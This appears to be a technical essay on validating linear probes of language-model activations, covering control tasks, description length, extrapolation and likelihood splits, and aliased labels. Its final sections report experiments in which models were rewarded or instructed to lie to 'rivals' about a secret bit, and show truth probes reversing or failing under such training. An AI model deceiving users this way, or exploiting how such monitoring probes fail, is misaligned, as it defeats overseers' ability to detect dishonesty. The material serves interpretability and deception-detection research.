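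For a small example, take 16 yes-or-no labels and two properties, A and B. Suppose the probe gives each correct label in a block the probability shown:

| Labels sent | Probability for A | Bits for A | Probability for B | Bits for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no probe yet | 2.0 | no probe yet | 2.0 |
| 3–4 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
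| Total | | 3.8 | | 9.5 |

Without a probe, either set of labels would take 16 bits to encode. After training on all 16 examples, both probes might classify every test example correctly. A still has the shorter code because its probe needed fewer examples to become accurate.

Voita and Titov measured description length on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds the word vectors before ELMo mixes in any context.

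| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer because the probe needed a lot of data to learn them. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

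A second version of the method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and removes unnecessary units. It gave similar results. After this removal, probes for real tags had between 33 and 75 units in each of their two hidden layers, and probes for random tags had between 137 and 481.

Description length also separated trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy did. On another part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 97.8 percent for ELMo's first layer and 95.7 percent for a version with random weights above the word vectors. The description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

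The method is still in use. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, combines online coding with a control task. By its criterion, a good probe should shorten the code for the real labels but not for the control labels.

### How a simple shortcut passes both checks

Neither selectivity nor code length shows which feature produced a probe's predictions. Control accuracy depends on how well a probe can store arbitrary labels, and a probe can use a shortcut without storing any. Code length depends on how quickly the predictions become accurate, which happens early if the shortcut is easy to read. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore claims too much when it says high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

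Suppose a shortcut agrees with a yes-or-no label on 95 percent of 10,000 different texts, half of them positive. A probe that reads only the shortcut will be 95 percent accurate. It cannot predict random labels for texts it has not seen, so control accuracy is 50 percent and selectivity is 45 points out of a possible 50. Once the probe has learned to trust the shortcut 95 percent of the time, the average cost of a label is

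−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

Encoding the whole dataset then takes about 2,900 bits, plus a little extra for the early blocks, compared with 10,000 bits without a probe. Random labels would not compress at all. The probe therefore passes both the control-task and description-length checks without detecting the property.

Something similar happened with real activations from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. The network never learned to work out a word's role in a sentence, so a probe can use only the word's own vector and a random mixture of its neighbours. Yet Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached a selectivity of 20.6 on this network, and on Voita and Titov's version, the code for part of speech was 38.5 times shorter than without a probe. This is probably because words with the same usual tag have similar vectors, so a single boundary can label thousands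 of nouns correctly but doesn't help with random tags. Control tasks are meant to expose probes that work from word identity, but they can miss one when the word vectors already group words by their usual tags.

At layer 0, "flour" has the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb, so no probe can tell the two uses apart. Voita and Titov count their layer 0 result as a success for description length, which did distinguish real tags from arbitrary ones. But for someone who wanted to know whether the probe read part of speech in context, the short code would have been misleading, and the selectivity of −2.6 points would have been the better warning.

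A shortcut can have a shorter code than the property. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, added pairs of features to film reviews and measured their description lengths in GPT-2. In one pair, the property was a high rating at the start of the text and the shortcut was the word "review" after the rating. The property took 207 bits and the shortcut 117. In another pair, the property took 159 bits and the shortcut 897. The shorter code therefore identifies the feature that is easier to read, whether that is the property or the shortcut. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of text-retrieval models, treats a short code as a predictor of the shortcuts a model will take. Training favors high-variance features, which may make some shortcuts even easier to learn.

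Many recent studies use a weaker control that shuffles the labels of individual examples. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect medical answers, and trained another on shuffled labels as a check against "spurious activation structure". A probe trained on shuffled labels should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on new examples regardless of which features the original probe used, so this control can catch a mistake such as test examples leaking into the training set, but it can't detect a shortcut. The real probe's AUROC fell by 0.21 on another exam dataset, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that its signal is partly bound to dataset structure.

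### Controls for a named shortcut

A defender of these checks can reply that they need a better baseline. In the example above, a probe that reads only the shortcut cannot average less than 0.29 bits per label in the long run, so a probe that averages less must also be using something else. The same comparison works for ELMo. The code length for real tags fell from 173 kilobits at layer 0 to 96 at layer 1, so the probe on layer 1 must have used context, although this could still be just the identity of the neighbouring words.

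Some recent studies combine a random-label control with a baseline classifier built on surface features of the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the labels and also trains a classifier on short character sequences from the text, without using the model's activations. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training data. It compares two sets of questions, and requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets.

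Random labels can also be designed around the shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so position is a shortcut. One control shuffles the success labels only among activations from the same position. This preserves the link between position and success, so a probe that reads only position would do equally well on real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, with an average AUROC gap of about 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B.

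For part of speech, the equivalent would be to shuffle the real tags among the occurrences of each word. "Flour" would keep its usual proportion of noun tags, but they would often be in the wrong sentences. A probe that had learned only each word's usual tag would do equally well on the real and shuffled tags, so its selectivity would be near zero. Hewitt and Liang's control breaks the link between words and their usual tags, so a probe that relies on this link can look selective.

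Even a well-designed control shows only that the probe uses something besides the named shortcut. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives an example in which the property *T* and the shortcut *N* are each 0 or 1. A probe whose score is *T* + 0.5*N* ranks every positive example above every negative one, so its AUROC is 1, the same as a probe that uses only *T*. Klein found such mixtures in probes trained to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training data, opinions of the service and the food agreed 90 percent of the time. Nine probes on Qwen2.5-7B were statistically tied for the best AUROC. Changing only the opinion of the food moved their service scores by 54 to 83 percent of the average gap between positive and negative service reviews. These probes also responded strongly when the opinion of the service changed, so comparing them with a baseline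 that used only the food opinion would not have exposed the problem.

All of these controls require someone to suspect the shortcut first and to have examples where it disagrees with the label. If position had predicted success perfectly, all the activations at a given position would have had the same label, and shuffling them would have changed nothing. Jayabahu's ally trials have the same problem, because any selectivity or code length calculated from them is the same for the true bit and the prescribed answer.

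## Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

A probe that always gives a word its most common tag will mislabel "flour" when it is a verb. Such cases are uncommon in ordinary text, so a random split puts a few in the training set and a few in the test set, where they hardly affect the score. In 2021, Kunz and Kuhlmann kept these cases out of the training set and tested the probe only on them. This was one of several extrapolation splits in their paper, which train a probe on examples scored as easy and test it on examples scored as hard. They reasoned that if a probe still does well on test examples that differ substantially from the training examples, there is more evidence that it uses abstract grammatical knowledge in the activations.

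### How an extrapolation split works

The method starts with a hardness score, a function *m* that gives each example *e* a number. A higher number means a harder example. The researcher then chooses two thresholds and forms two sets:

- easy set: all examples with *m*(*e*) < *m*₁
- hard set: all examples with *m*(*e*) > *m*₂

The probe trains on the easy set and is tested on the hard set. Examples between the thresholds *m*₁ and *m*₂ belong to neither set. The distance *m*₂ − *m*₁ determines how far the probe has to extrapolate. For most scores, Kunz and Kuhlmann set *m*₁ at the median and *m*₂ at the 75th percentile. The method needs no new annotation because it only rearranges an existing dataset.

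They tried it on two tasks, part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling. In dependency labelling, the probe receives the activations of two grammatically linked words and predicts the relation between them, such as subject or object. The examples came from 2,000 sentences of annotated English web text, half for training and half for testing. The activations came from BERT's input layer (layer 0) and all 12 layers above it. On random splits, tagging probes usually exceed 95 percent accuracy on BERT's contextual layers, and dependency probes can exceed 90 percent on the best ones.

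Each experiment compares three setups:

| Setup | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | all | all |
| Control | all | hard only |
| Extrapolation | easy only | hard only |

A low extrapolation score could result from leaving the harder examples out of training, or from test examples that are difficult for any probe, perhaps because the sentences are ambiguous or the annotators made mistakes. To separate these causes, the control probe is trained on all the training data and tested on the same hard examples. The gap between the standard and control scores measures how hard the test examples are, and the gap between the control and extrapolation scores measures the effect of training only on easier examples.

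Suppose the standard score is 95 percent and the extrapolation score is 68 percent. If the control score is 70 percent, almost all of the drop comes from the test examples. If it is 93 percent, almost all of the drop comes from the restricted training set. In the second case only, Kunz and Kuhlmann say there is no evidence that the probe uses linguistic knowledge in the activations.

The easy set is also smaller than the full training set, in some experiments only half the size, but this had little effect on accuracy. Removing half of the training examples at random lowered accuracy by at most one point.

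### Six ways to score hardness

The sentence "Bakers flour the big old wooden board" illustrates two of the scores. The most-frequent-tag score is 0 if a word has the tag it carries most often in the training sentences, and 1 otherwise. "Flour" is a verb here, so it scores 1 if it is most often a noun in the training sentences. The arc-length score applies to dependency labelling, where an arc links two grammatically related words. Its length is the number of positions from one word to the other, so neighbouring words have an arc of length 1, and "flour" and "board" have an arc of length 5. The thresholds for arc length were 2 and 4, so the probe trained only on neighbouring words and was tested on words at least five positions apart.

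| Word | Usual tag | Tag here | Most-frequent-tag split | Linked to | Relation | Arc length | Arc-length split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakers | noun | noun | easy | flour | subject | 1 | easy |
| flour | noun | verb | hard | (main verb) | | | |
| the | determiner | determiner | easy | board | determiner | 4 | unused |
| big | adjective | adjective | easy | board | modifier | 3 | unused |
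| old | adjective | adjective | easy | board | modifier | 2 | unused |
| wooden | adjective | adjective | easy | board | modifier | 1 | easy |
| board | noun | noun | easy | flour | object | 5 | hard |

In a softer version of the arc-length split, Kunz and Kuhlmann raised *m*₁ to 3, so the link between "old" and "board" would also count as easy.

Sentence length is the simplest difficulty score, and it gives every word in a sentence the same value. One pair of thresholds, from a 1949 guide to readable writing, counts sentences of fewer than 17 words as easy and those of more than 29 as hard. A second pair, 23 and 34 words, uses the median and 75th percentile of sentence length. All seven words in the example are easy under either pair.

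Tag proportions is a graded version of the most-frequent-tag score. It equals 1 − *f*, where *f* is the share of the word's training occurrences that have the given tag. If "flour" is a noun in nine of its ten training occurrences and a verb in the other, it scores 0.1 as a noun and 0.9 as a verb. A word that never occurs in the training sentences scores 1.

The last two scores depend on how a probe learns, so finding them for "flour" would require running the experiment. Kunz and Kuhlmann first trained ten classifiers of the same design as the probe on all the training examples, each from a different random start. The loss score is an example's average loss across the ten, which is high when they give the correct label a low probability. The speed-of-learning score uses seven checkpoints early in training, after 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 batches of examples. If the ten classifiers label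 an example correctly *c* times out of a possible 70, its score is 1/(*c* + 1). Scores range from 1/71, for an example that all ten get right at every checkpoint, to 1, for an example that none of them ever gets right.

### Sentence length and the learning-based scores

Sentence length made little difference to tagging. The probe trained on short sentences was usually one or two points behind the control and never more than three, and the smaller training set may account for much of that. Sentence length affected dependency labelling more. With the thresholds from the readability guide, the extrapolation probe scored up to 8 points below the standard one, with the largest gap at layer 10. This is expected, because long sentences still contain many easy words and most words' tags depend only on nearby words, whereas grammatical relations depend on more of the sentence.

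Length can be a much bigger problem for other probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on very long inputs and many-turn conversations, two shifts that are also difficult for the language models themselves.

The speed-of-learning split produced the largest gap between control and extrapolation. The control did about as well as the standard probe, and on dependency labelling it did slightly better at every layer except layer 0. So the "hard" examples were not especially hard, and the drop in accuracy came from training only on examples that the classifiers had learned quickly. Accuracy also kept falling towards the higher layers, whereas probes for grammar normally do best in the middle layers.

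Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that the easy set lacked some patterns. A probe trained only on quickly learned examples doesn't need to learn anything more complicated to fit them, and it can't extrapolate to harder cases of a pattern missing from its training data. They consider the score hard to interpret because it doesn't show what the easy examples have in common, so they could only guess which patterns were missing.

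They trust the loss score even less because it is close to circular. It selects the examples that a nearly identical probe got wrong, and the probe is then tested on them. Suppose a probe tags 95 percent of words correctly. If the quarter of words with the highest loss contains all of its mistakes, its accuracy on that quarter is 80 percent, whichever feature it uses. The control scores were lower for this split than for any other. On tagging, the extrapolation probe was mostly close to the control, except for an extreme drop in layers 6 to 8, where the other two setups did best. The drop has no obvious explanation, because the loss score doesn't show what the high-loss examples have in common.

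### Unusual tags

The most-frequent-tag split tests more directly whether a probe relies on word identity. A table of each word's usual tag would classify every training example correctly (apart from ties) but misclassify every test word seen in training.

The extrapolation probe scored 23 to 42 points below the standard probe, depending on the layer, while the control scored 11 to 35 points below the standard probe. Accuracy was very low in the first layers and much better in the higher ones. The extrapolation probe also trailed the control by the most in the early layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the probe relies heavily on the word form, at least in the first layers, and on more general information in later ones.

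The control probe is an ordinary probe trained on the full range of cases, the same kind a researcher uses when reporting 95 percent accuracy on a random split. It could have learned from the unusual cases in its training data, but it still lost at least 11 points when tested only on such cases. Under the paper's rule, a low control score shows only that the test set is hard. But when the test set consists of counterexamples to a particular shortcut, a low score is also a reason to suspect that the ordinary probe uses that shortcut.

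The extrapolation probe is separate from the ordinary probe, and its training data contained no counterexamples. In every example, the correct tag was also the word's usual tag, so the probe could fit the data by learning either one, as in the two-feature example with perfect agreement. Its failures show which of the two this kind of training favours when both fit, and they may overstate how much the ordinary probe depends on word identity.

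The results also allow a fairly positive reading. If the standard probe scored about 95 percent at the better layers, a gap of 23 points would mean the extrapolation probe scored roughly 70 percent on the hard words. A lookup table could not reach that accuracy unless most of the hard words were missing from its training data.

Some of the hard words were probably missing from the training sentences. At layer 0, before BERT has mixed in any context, an extrapolation probe should get almost every familiar hard word wrong. Yet no layer lost more than 42 points, so even if the standard probe scored only 80 percent at layer 0, the extrapolation probe scored at least 38. This is probably because new words also count as hard, as they explicitly do under tag proportions. A new word has no usual tag, but a probe can often guess its tag from its resemblance to known words. Separate scores for new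 words and for familiar words with unusual tags would make the result much easier to interpret.

The test words are the same at every layer, so the improvement from layer 0 to the higher layers suggests that the probe uses context that BERT has added. That context could be only the identity of the neighbouring words. In "flour the board", the following "the" is a good clue that "flour" is a verb, and a probe could learn this from "eat the" and "open the", where the verbs have their usual tags. The split removes the benefit of knowing the word itself, but the probe can still rely on neighbouring words in this way.

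The tag-proportions split was easier. About half of its hard examples had the word's most frequent tag, because a word like "that", often used in several ways, can score as fairly hard even with that tag. As a result, the extrapolation probe came closer to the control. Kunz and Kuhlmann prefer the most-frequent-tag version, which they think is better motivated and more informative. It applies to any task that assigns words one of a limited number of labels, such as recognising names or choosing between the senses of a word.

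### Long arcs and missing relations

Splitting by arc length had a much stronger effect. A probe trained only on arcs between neighbouring words scored at most 46 percent at any layer on arcs of length 5 or more. Adding arcs of length 2 to the training set raised the best score to 62 percent, while the control reached 85 percent on the same test. Kunz and Kuhlmann regard arc length as one of their two most useful scores, and conclude that this split provides no evidence that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge.

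Another possible explanation for the drop is that changing the length of the arcs also changes which relations are in the training set. Adjectives usually stand right next to their nouns, so arcs of length 1 include many modifiers. A verb and the clause that modifies it are seldom neighbours. In "We left because it rained", for example, "left" and "rained" are three positions apart. A training set of neighbouring words only will contain very few examples of this relation, or none, and a probe cannot learn to predict a label that is absent from its training data. If a third of the long arcs had relations that were missing from the training set, even a probe that labelled every other arc correctly would score no more than 67 percent.

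The proportions of the remaining relations also change. A probe trained on neighbours learns which labels are common among them and will tend to favour those labels on long arcs, where they may be rare.

The control can't separate these effects from a failure to extrapolate, because the control probe trained on arcs of every length and so saw all the relations. The gap between control and extrapolation includes the effect of everything missing from the short-arc training set. The improvement in the softer split doesn't separate them either, because arcs of length 2 are closer in length to the test arcs but also add relations that neighbouring words rarely have.

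A related result on more recent probes makes this explanation more plausible. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on AI-written conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions, each of which covers several kinds of conversation. For each, only about 7 to 11 training examples of a typical kind gave the probe half of its eventual improvement. When Checkervarty left out the kind being tested, the high-stakes probe still achieved 95 percent of the improvement it got from the full set, while the instruction probe achieved only about two thirds. Both labels were always present in training, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that a gap in what the training data cover can reduce a probe's improvement even when no single kind is hard to learn.

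It is also unclear which shortcut the arc-length split would expose. A probe that used only the identities of the two words could learn that "the" linked to a noun is a determiner, and this rule works equally well whether the words are one or four apart. The low score shows that what the probe learned from neighbouring words did not carry over to distant ones, but it doesn't establish that the probe had learned a shortcut.

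The result doesn't show that BERT's activations lack the information either, as Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge. They write that the probe may have focused on other features, since infinitely many predictors approximate any given target. Their control used the same activations for the same test arcs and reached up to 85 percent, so the relations were decodable. They accept the risk of missing real knowledge because they think ordinary probes tend to overestimate what the activations contain. They think researchers should, for now, worry more about false positives than false negatives.

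### Likelihood splits

A year later, Godbole and Jia (2022) used a similar method to test whole models in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*. They used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely each text in a dataset was, then put the less likely texts in the test set and the more likely ones in the training set. The idea is that a system that really handles language should cope with unusual sentences after learning from common ones.

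They used three datasets. In Spider, a model turns a question into a database query. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In BoolQ, it answers a yes-or-no question about a passage. They also tried the splits in reverse, training on the unlikely texts and testing on the likely ones. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Model | Random split | Likelihood split | Reversed split |
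|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | T5-base | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.9 |
| SNLI | ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 82.6 | 96.7 |
| BoolQ | ELECTRA-large | 85.5 | 82.6 | 85.8 |

On Spider, the error rate rose from 21.4 to 34 percent, a relative increase of 59 percent. The relative increase was 93 percent on SNLI and, for another model, RoBERTa-large, 33 percent on BoolQ. The reversed splits were mostly as easy as random ones or easier, so a difference between training and test data was not enough to cause the increase in errors. The models had trouble with the unlikely texts in particular.

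The unlikely texts might be harder for a model trained on any data, a question Kunz and Kuhlmann answered with their control. Godbole and Jia did not take a model trained on all the data and test it on only the unlikely texts, but comparing their human and model results helps. On the unlikely SNLI texts, human accuracy fell by about 5 points, from 88.7 to 83.6 percent, while ELECTRA-large's accuracy fell by 8.4 points. Some of the unlikely examples must therefore be ambiguous or mislabelled, though probably not enough to explain the model's whole drop.

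The other result comes from Spider, where each query has a difficulty rating. In one version of the likelihood split, T5-base scored 64.8 percent on the development set (held-out data for checking models before the final test), compared with 80.6 percent on a random split. Godbole and Jia reweighted the random split's accuracy for each difficulty rating to match the likelihood split's mix of easy and hard queries, which gave a score of about 77 percent. The harder mix therefore explains less than a quarter of the drop. T5-base did worse within every difficulty rating, including the easiest.

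Likelihood splits also avoid some of the problems with the arc-length and loss scores. For SNLI and BoolQ, Godbole and Jia split the examples for each label separately, so that the training and test sets had the same mix of labels. For Spider, they moved examples between the two sets until every building block of the test queries appeared at least once in training. Dependency labelling data could also be split separately for each relation, with the shortest arcs used for training and the longest for testing. No relation would be missing, although a "long" determiner arc might be shorter than a "short" arc between clauses.

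The scoring model, GPT-2, was also different from most of the models tested. Even when GPT-2 itself was tested on Spider, it scored 8.8 points below T5-base on the likelihood split, about the same as its 9.3-point deficit on a random split. So the main complaint about the loss score, that it singles out the weaknesses of the model used to create the split, did not apply here.

Likelihood splits do not isolate a specific cause of difficulty. Unlikely texts tend to be longer, with rarer words and more complex grammar, and Godbole and Jia say that the properties they examined do not fully explain why the splits are hard. They checked for one known shortcut on SNLI, where a model can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. A RoBERTa-large model that was given only the second sentence scored 70.2 percent on random splits and 64.6 percent on the likelihood split, so the shortcut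 was less useful but still present. They also warn that the training set may not teach everything the test set requires, which is the same concern as with missing relations.

### Probes trained on easier questions

More recent studies have trained probes on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, usually for a different reason. People can label easy questions reliably but can't do the same for very hard ones, so it would be useful if a probe trained on easy questions also worked on the very hard ones.

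Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that this often works. They fitted Llama-2-70B, a large language model, to easy questions by several methods, including linear probes. The probe scored the activations for each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, and the highest-scoring answer was its prediction. They measured success by the share of the supervision gap recovered:

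(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is the accuracy on hard questions after fitting to easy questions, fitting to hard questions, or no fitting. For example, if the model scores 50 percent with no fitting, 58 percent after easy questions and 60 percent after hard ones, fitting to easy questions has recovered 80 percent of the gap. Across several datasets and ways of measuring hardness, the share recovered was usually between 70 and 100 percent. The paper's main results come from putting example questions in the model's prompt, but it reports that the finding also held for linear probes.

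Good performance on harder questions doesn't contradict the large drops on BERT, because "hard" means something different here. A college physics question is hard for the model or a person to answer, but it isn't a counterexample to any particular shortcut. If the right answers tended to be longer than the wrong ones at every level, a probe that picked the longest answer would do as well on the college questions as on the school ones. The result is therefore useful, but it is weak evidence about what information the probe uses.

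Hase and colleagues compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, using 160 examples of either kind for the probes, whereas Kunz and Kuhlmann trained their control on everything. Using equal numbers removes any effect of dataset size. But because the comparison probe is trained only on hard questions, it may be a less demanding benchmark than a probe trained on the full range.

The result may also depend on how one measures hardness. Hase and colleagues used seven measures, including school grade, number of reasoning steps and question length, and found that they correlated only weakly with one another. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, replaced such measures with one based on thousands of language models. They estimated an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *β* for each question, so that the probability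 of a right answer was

1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *β*))).

Kordi and colleagues then sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty and fine-tuned whole models on one group at a time. Models did best on groups close in difficulty to the training group. The benefit of fine-tuning shrank as the gap grew, and sometimes the fine-tuned model did worse than the original. They argue that earlier studies overestimated how well models generalise from easy to hard questions, partly because measures of difficulty designed around people can group questions that models find easy with ones they find hard. For instance, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with their measure of difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. They did not test probes, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but probe researchers also have to choose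 how to measure difficulty.

The closest recent equivalent to the arc-length experiment is *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026). They trained linear probes on four language models to distinguish true statements from false ones, and ranked the statements by the number of steps needed to check them. The simplest statements gave the country a city was in, and harder ones gave the number of cities on a list that were in a given country.

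On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained usable information about whether these statements were true. Half of the statements in each set were true, which rules out missing labels as the cause of the lower score.

A model can check a statement about two cities by comparing two facts, without counting. Truth became decodable at about the same early layers for these statements as for the simpler ones, but only at later layers for longer lists. Poulis and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses this easier method for two cities. If so, the probe may have learned to read the result of a comparison that the model does not make for longer lists. However, the harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues say they cannot rule out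 an effect of length.

Their arithmetic results show again why a comparison probe is necessary. A probe trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three. But under one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on new ones, so there was very little for any linear probe to find, whether or not it had to extrapolate.

As with BERT, the early layers were the least reliable. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on simple statements did almost perfectly on new simple statements but ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both.

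Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) got better results from probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. Each of their 12 datasets had a hardness score, such as the size of the smaller number in an addition problem or the average loss of a set of language models on the question. A probe trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions did only slightly worse on the hardest quarter than one trained without this restriction.

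Mallen and colleagues then took the probes trained on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best method predicted the correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. For comparison, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. In this test, both the questions were harder and the correct answer no longer matched the answer the model had learned to give. The two answers were the same in Alice's prompts, so a probe trained on those prompts could have learned to predict either.

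## Splits that separate two labels which usually agree

Two labels are aliased if they have the same value on every training example. In Mallen and colleagues' prompts for Alice, the correct answer and the answer the model had learned to give were aliased. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's most-frequent-tag split, a word's actual tag and its usual tag are aliased, because the training set contains only words that carry their usual tag. A probe trained on such data may learn either label or a mixture of the two, and more examples of the same kind won't show which.

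A crossed design avoids this by varying two factors independently, so that every combination occurs. Two yes-or-no labels give four groups of examples, or cells. The labels agree in two cells and conflict in the other two. A researcher can test an existing probe on the conflict cells to find out which label it predicts. They can also add those cells to the training data to push a new probe toward the intended label.

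### Why training cannot choose between aliased labels

For any given weights, a probe's training loss depends only on the activations and the labels. If two lists of labels are identical, the same training procedure therefore produces the same probe. As Jayabahu points out, a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on ally trials are the same probe. Using a larger probe, penalising large weights or testing on held-out ally trials doesn't change this.

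On rival trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are complements, meaning that one is 1 whenever the other is 0. Replacing a label with its complement turns every positive example into a negative one and vice versa. In the pairs that AUROC counts, every right order then becomes wrong and every wrong order right, and ties still count as half. Therefore

AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

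Here are four invented rival trials:

| Probe score | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Only one of the four pairs is in the right order for the true bit (0.3 above 0.2), so the AUROC is 0.25. The other three are in the right order for the prescribed answer, so the AUROC for that label is 0.75. Likewise, if an ally-trained probe detects the true bit with an AUROC of 0.1, it detects the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.9.

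### The ally and rival game

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt states the secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model replies with one of two letters. The letters and their meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't work out the answer just by detecting which letter the model is about to produce. If the bit is 1, and K stands for 1 and L for 0, the labels are:

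| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

Jayabahu trained some models with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, and instructed others to do so in the system prompt. The probes were logistic regressions on the activation just before the answer. One probe trained on ally trials only and the other on both kinds. The table shows their AUROC for the true bit on held-out rival trials, at the final layer:

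| Model | False answers to rivals (%) | Ally-trained probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6 | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, less successful run | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

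The mixed probe had a larger training set (about 700 examples, compared with 350), which may have helped it reach 1.000 but is unlikely to explain the reversal. Having too few examples would normally move an AUROC towards 0.5, not towards 0, and doubling the number of ally trials would only add examples on which the labels agree.

The models in the last two rows had not learned the game. They told allies the truth but gave every rival the same bit, which was false about half the time. The prescribed answer on rival trials was still the complement of the true bit, but the ally-trained probes mostly tracked the true bit. Training on data where the two labels agree therefore doesn't force a probe to follow the wrong one. The outcome depends on how the activations encode each label, which can differ between layers of the same model. For example, where the ally-trained probes were reversed at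 the final layer, those at some earlier layers ranked the rival trials perfectly.

A model that plays the game perfectly always gives the prescribed answer, so these tests cannot show whether the reversed probes track the answer the model should give or the answer it is about to give. Trials in which the model makes a mistake could separate the two, but Jayabahu does not report that comparison.

The mixed probe might only be reading a copy of the bit from the system prompt. To test this, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit, for instance from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. When an instructed Gemma-2-9B had to work it out, a mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The delay is good evidence that the later layers contained the result of the comparison. However, this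 version isn't an exact repeat of the main experiment, because no model reliably deceived rivals in it.

A reversed score does not by itself show that training taught a model to hide the truth. On Llama-3.1-8B, an ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 when the model had only been instructed to deceive. But the instructed model lied on just 73.5 percent of rival trials. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of rewarded and instructed models from other families. All of these models lied to every rival, and the AUROC was 0.000 for all of them.

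### Refitted and frozen probes

A researcher can compare several prompts or stages of training by training a new probe for each one (refitting) or by training a single probe and applying it unchanged to all of them (freezing). When two labels usually agree, each refitted probe may learn a different mixture of them, so the scores can differ even if the information in the activations does not.

Jayabahu tested this with 15 system prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals, in different words and with different force. Jayabahu trained a probe on one prompt's ally trials and froze it, then also refitted a probe for each of the other 14 prompts on that prompt's own ally trials. On rival trials, AUROCs for the true bit ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen probe.

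The largest gap was on a prompt where both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The frozen probe's score shows that the true bit was decodable there, so the low score is due more to the refitted probe than to the model. The model's behaviour didn't explain the differences in the refitted probes' scores. Two prompts led the model to lie to rivals at almost the same rate (80.3 and 80.5 percent), but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

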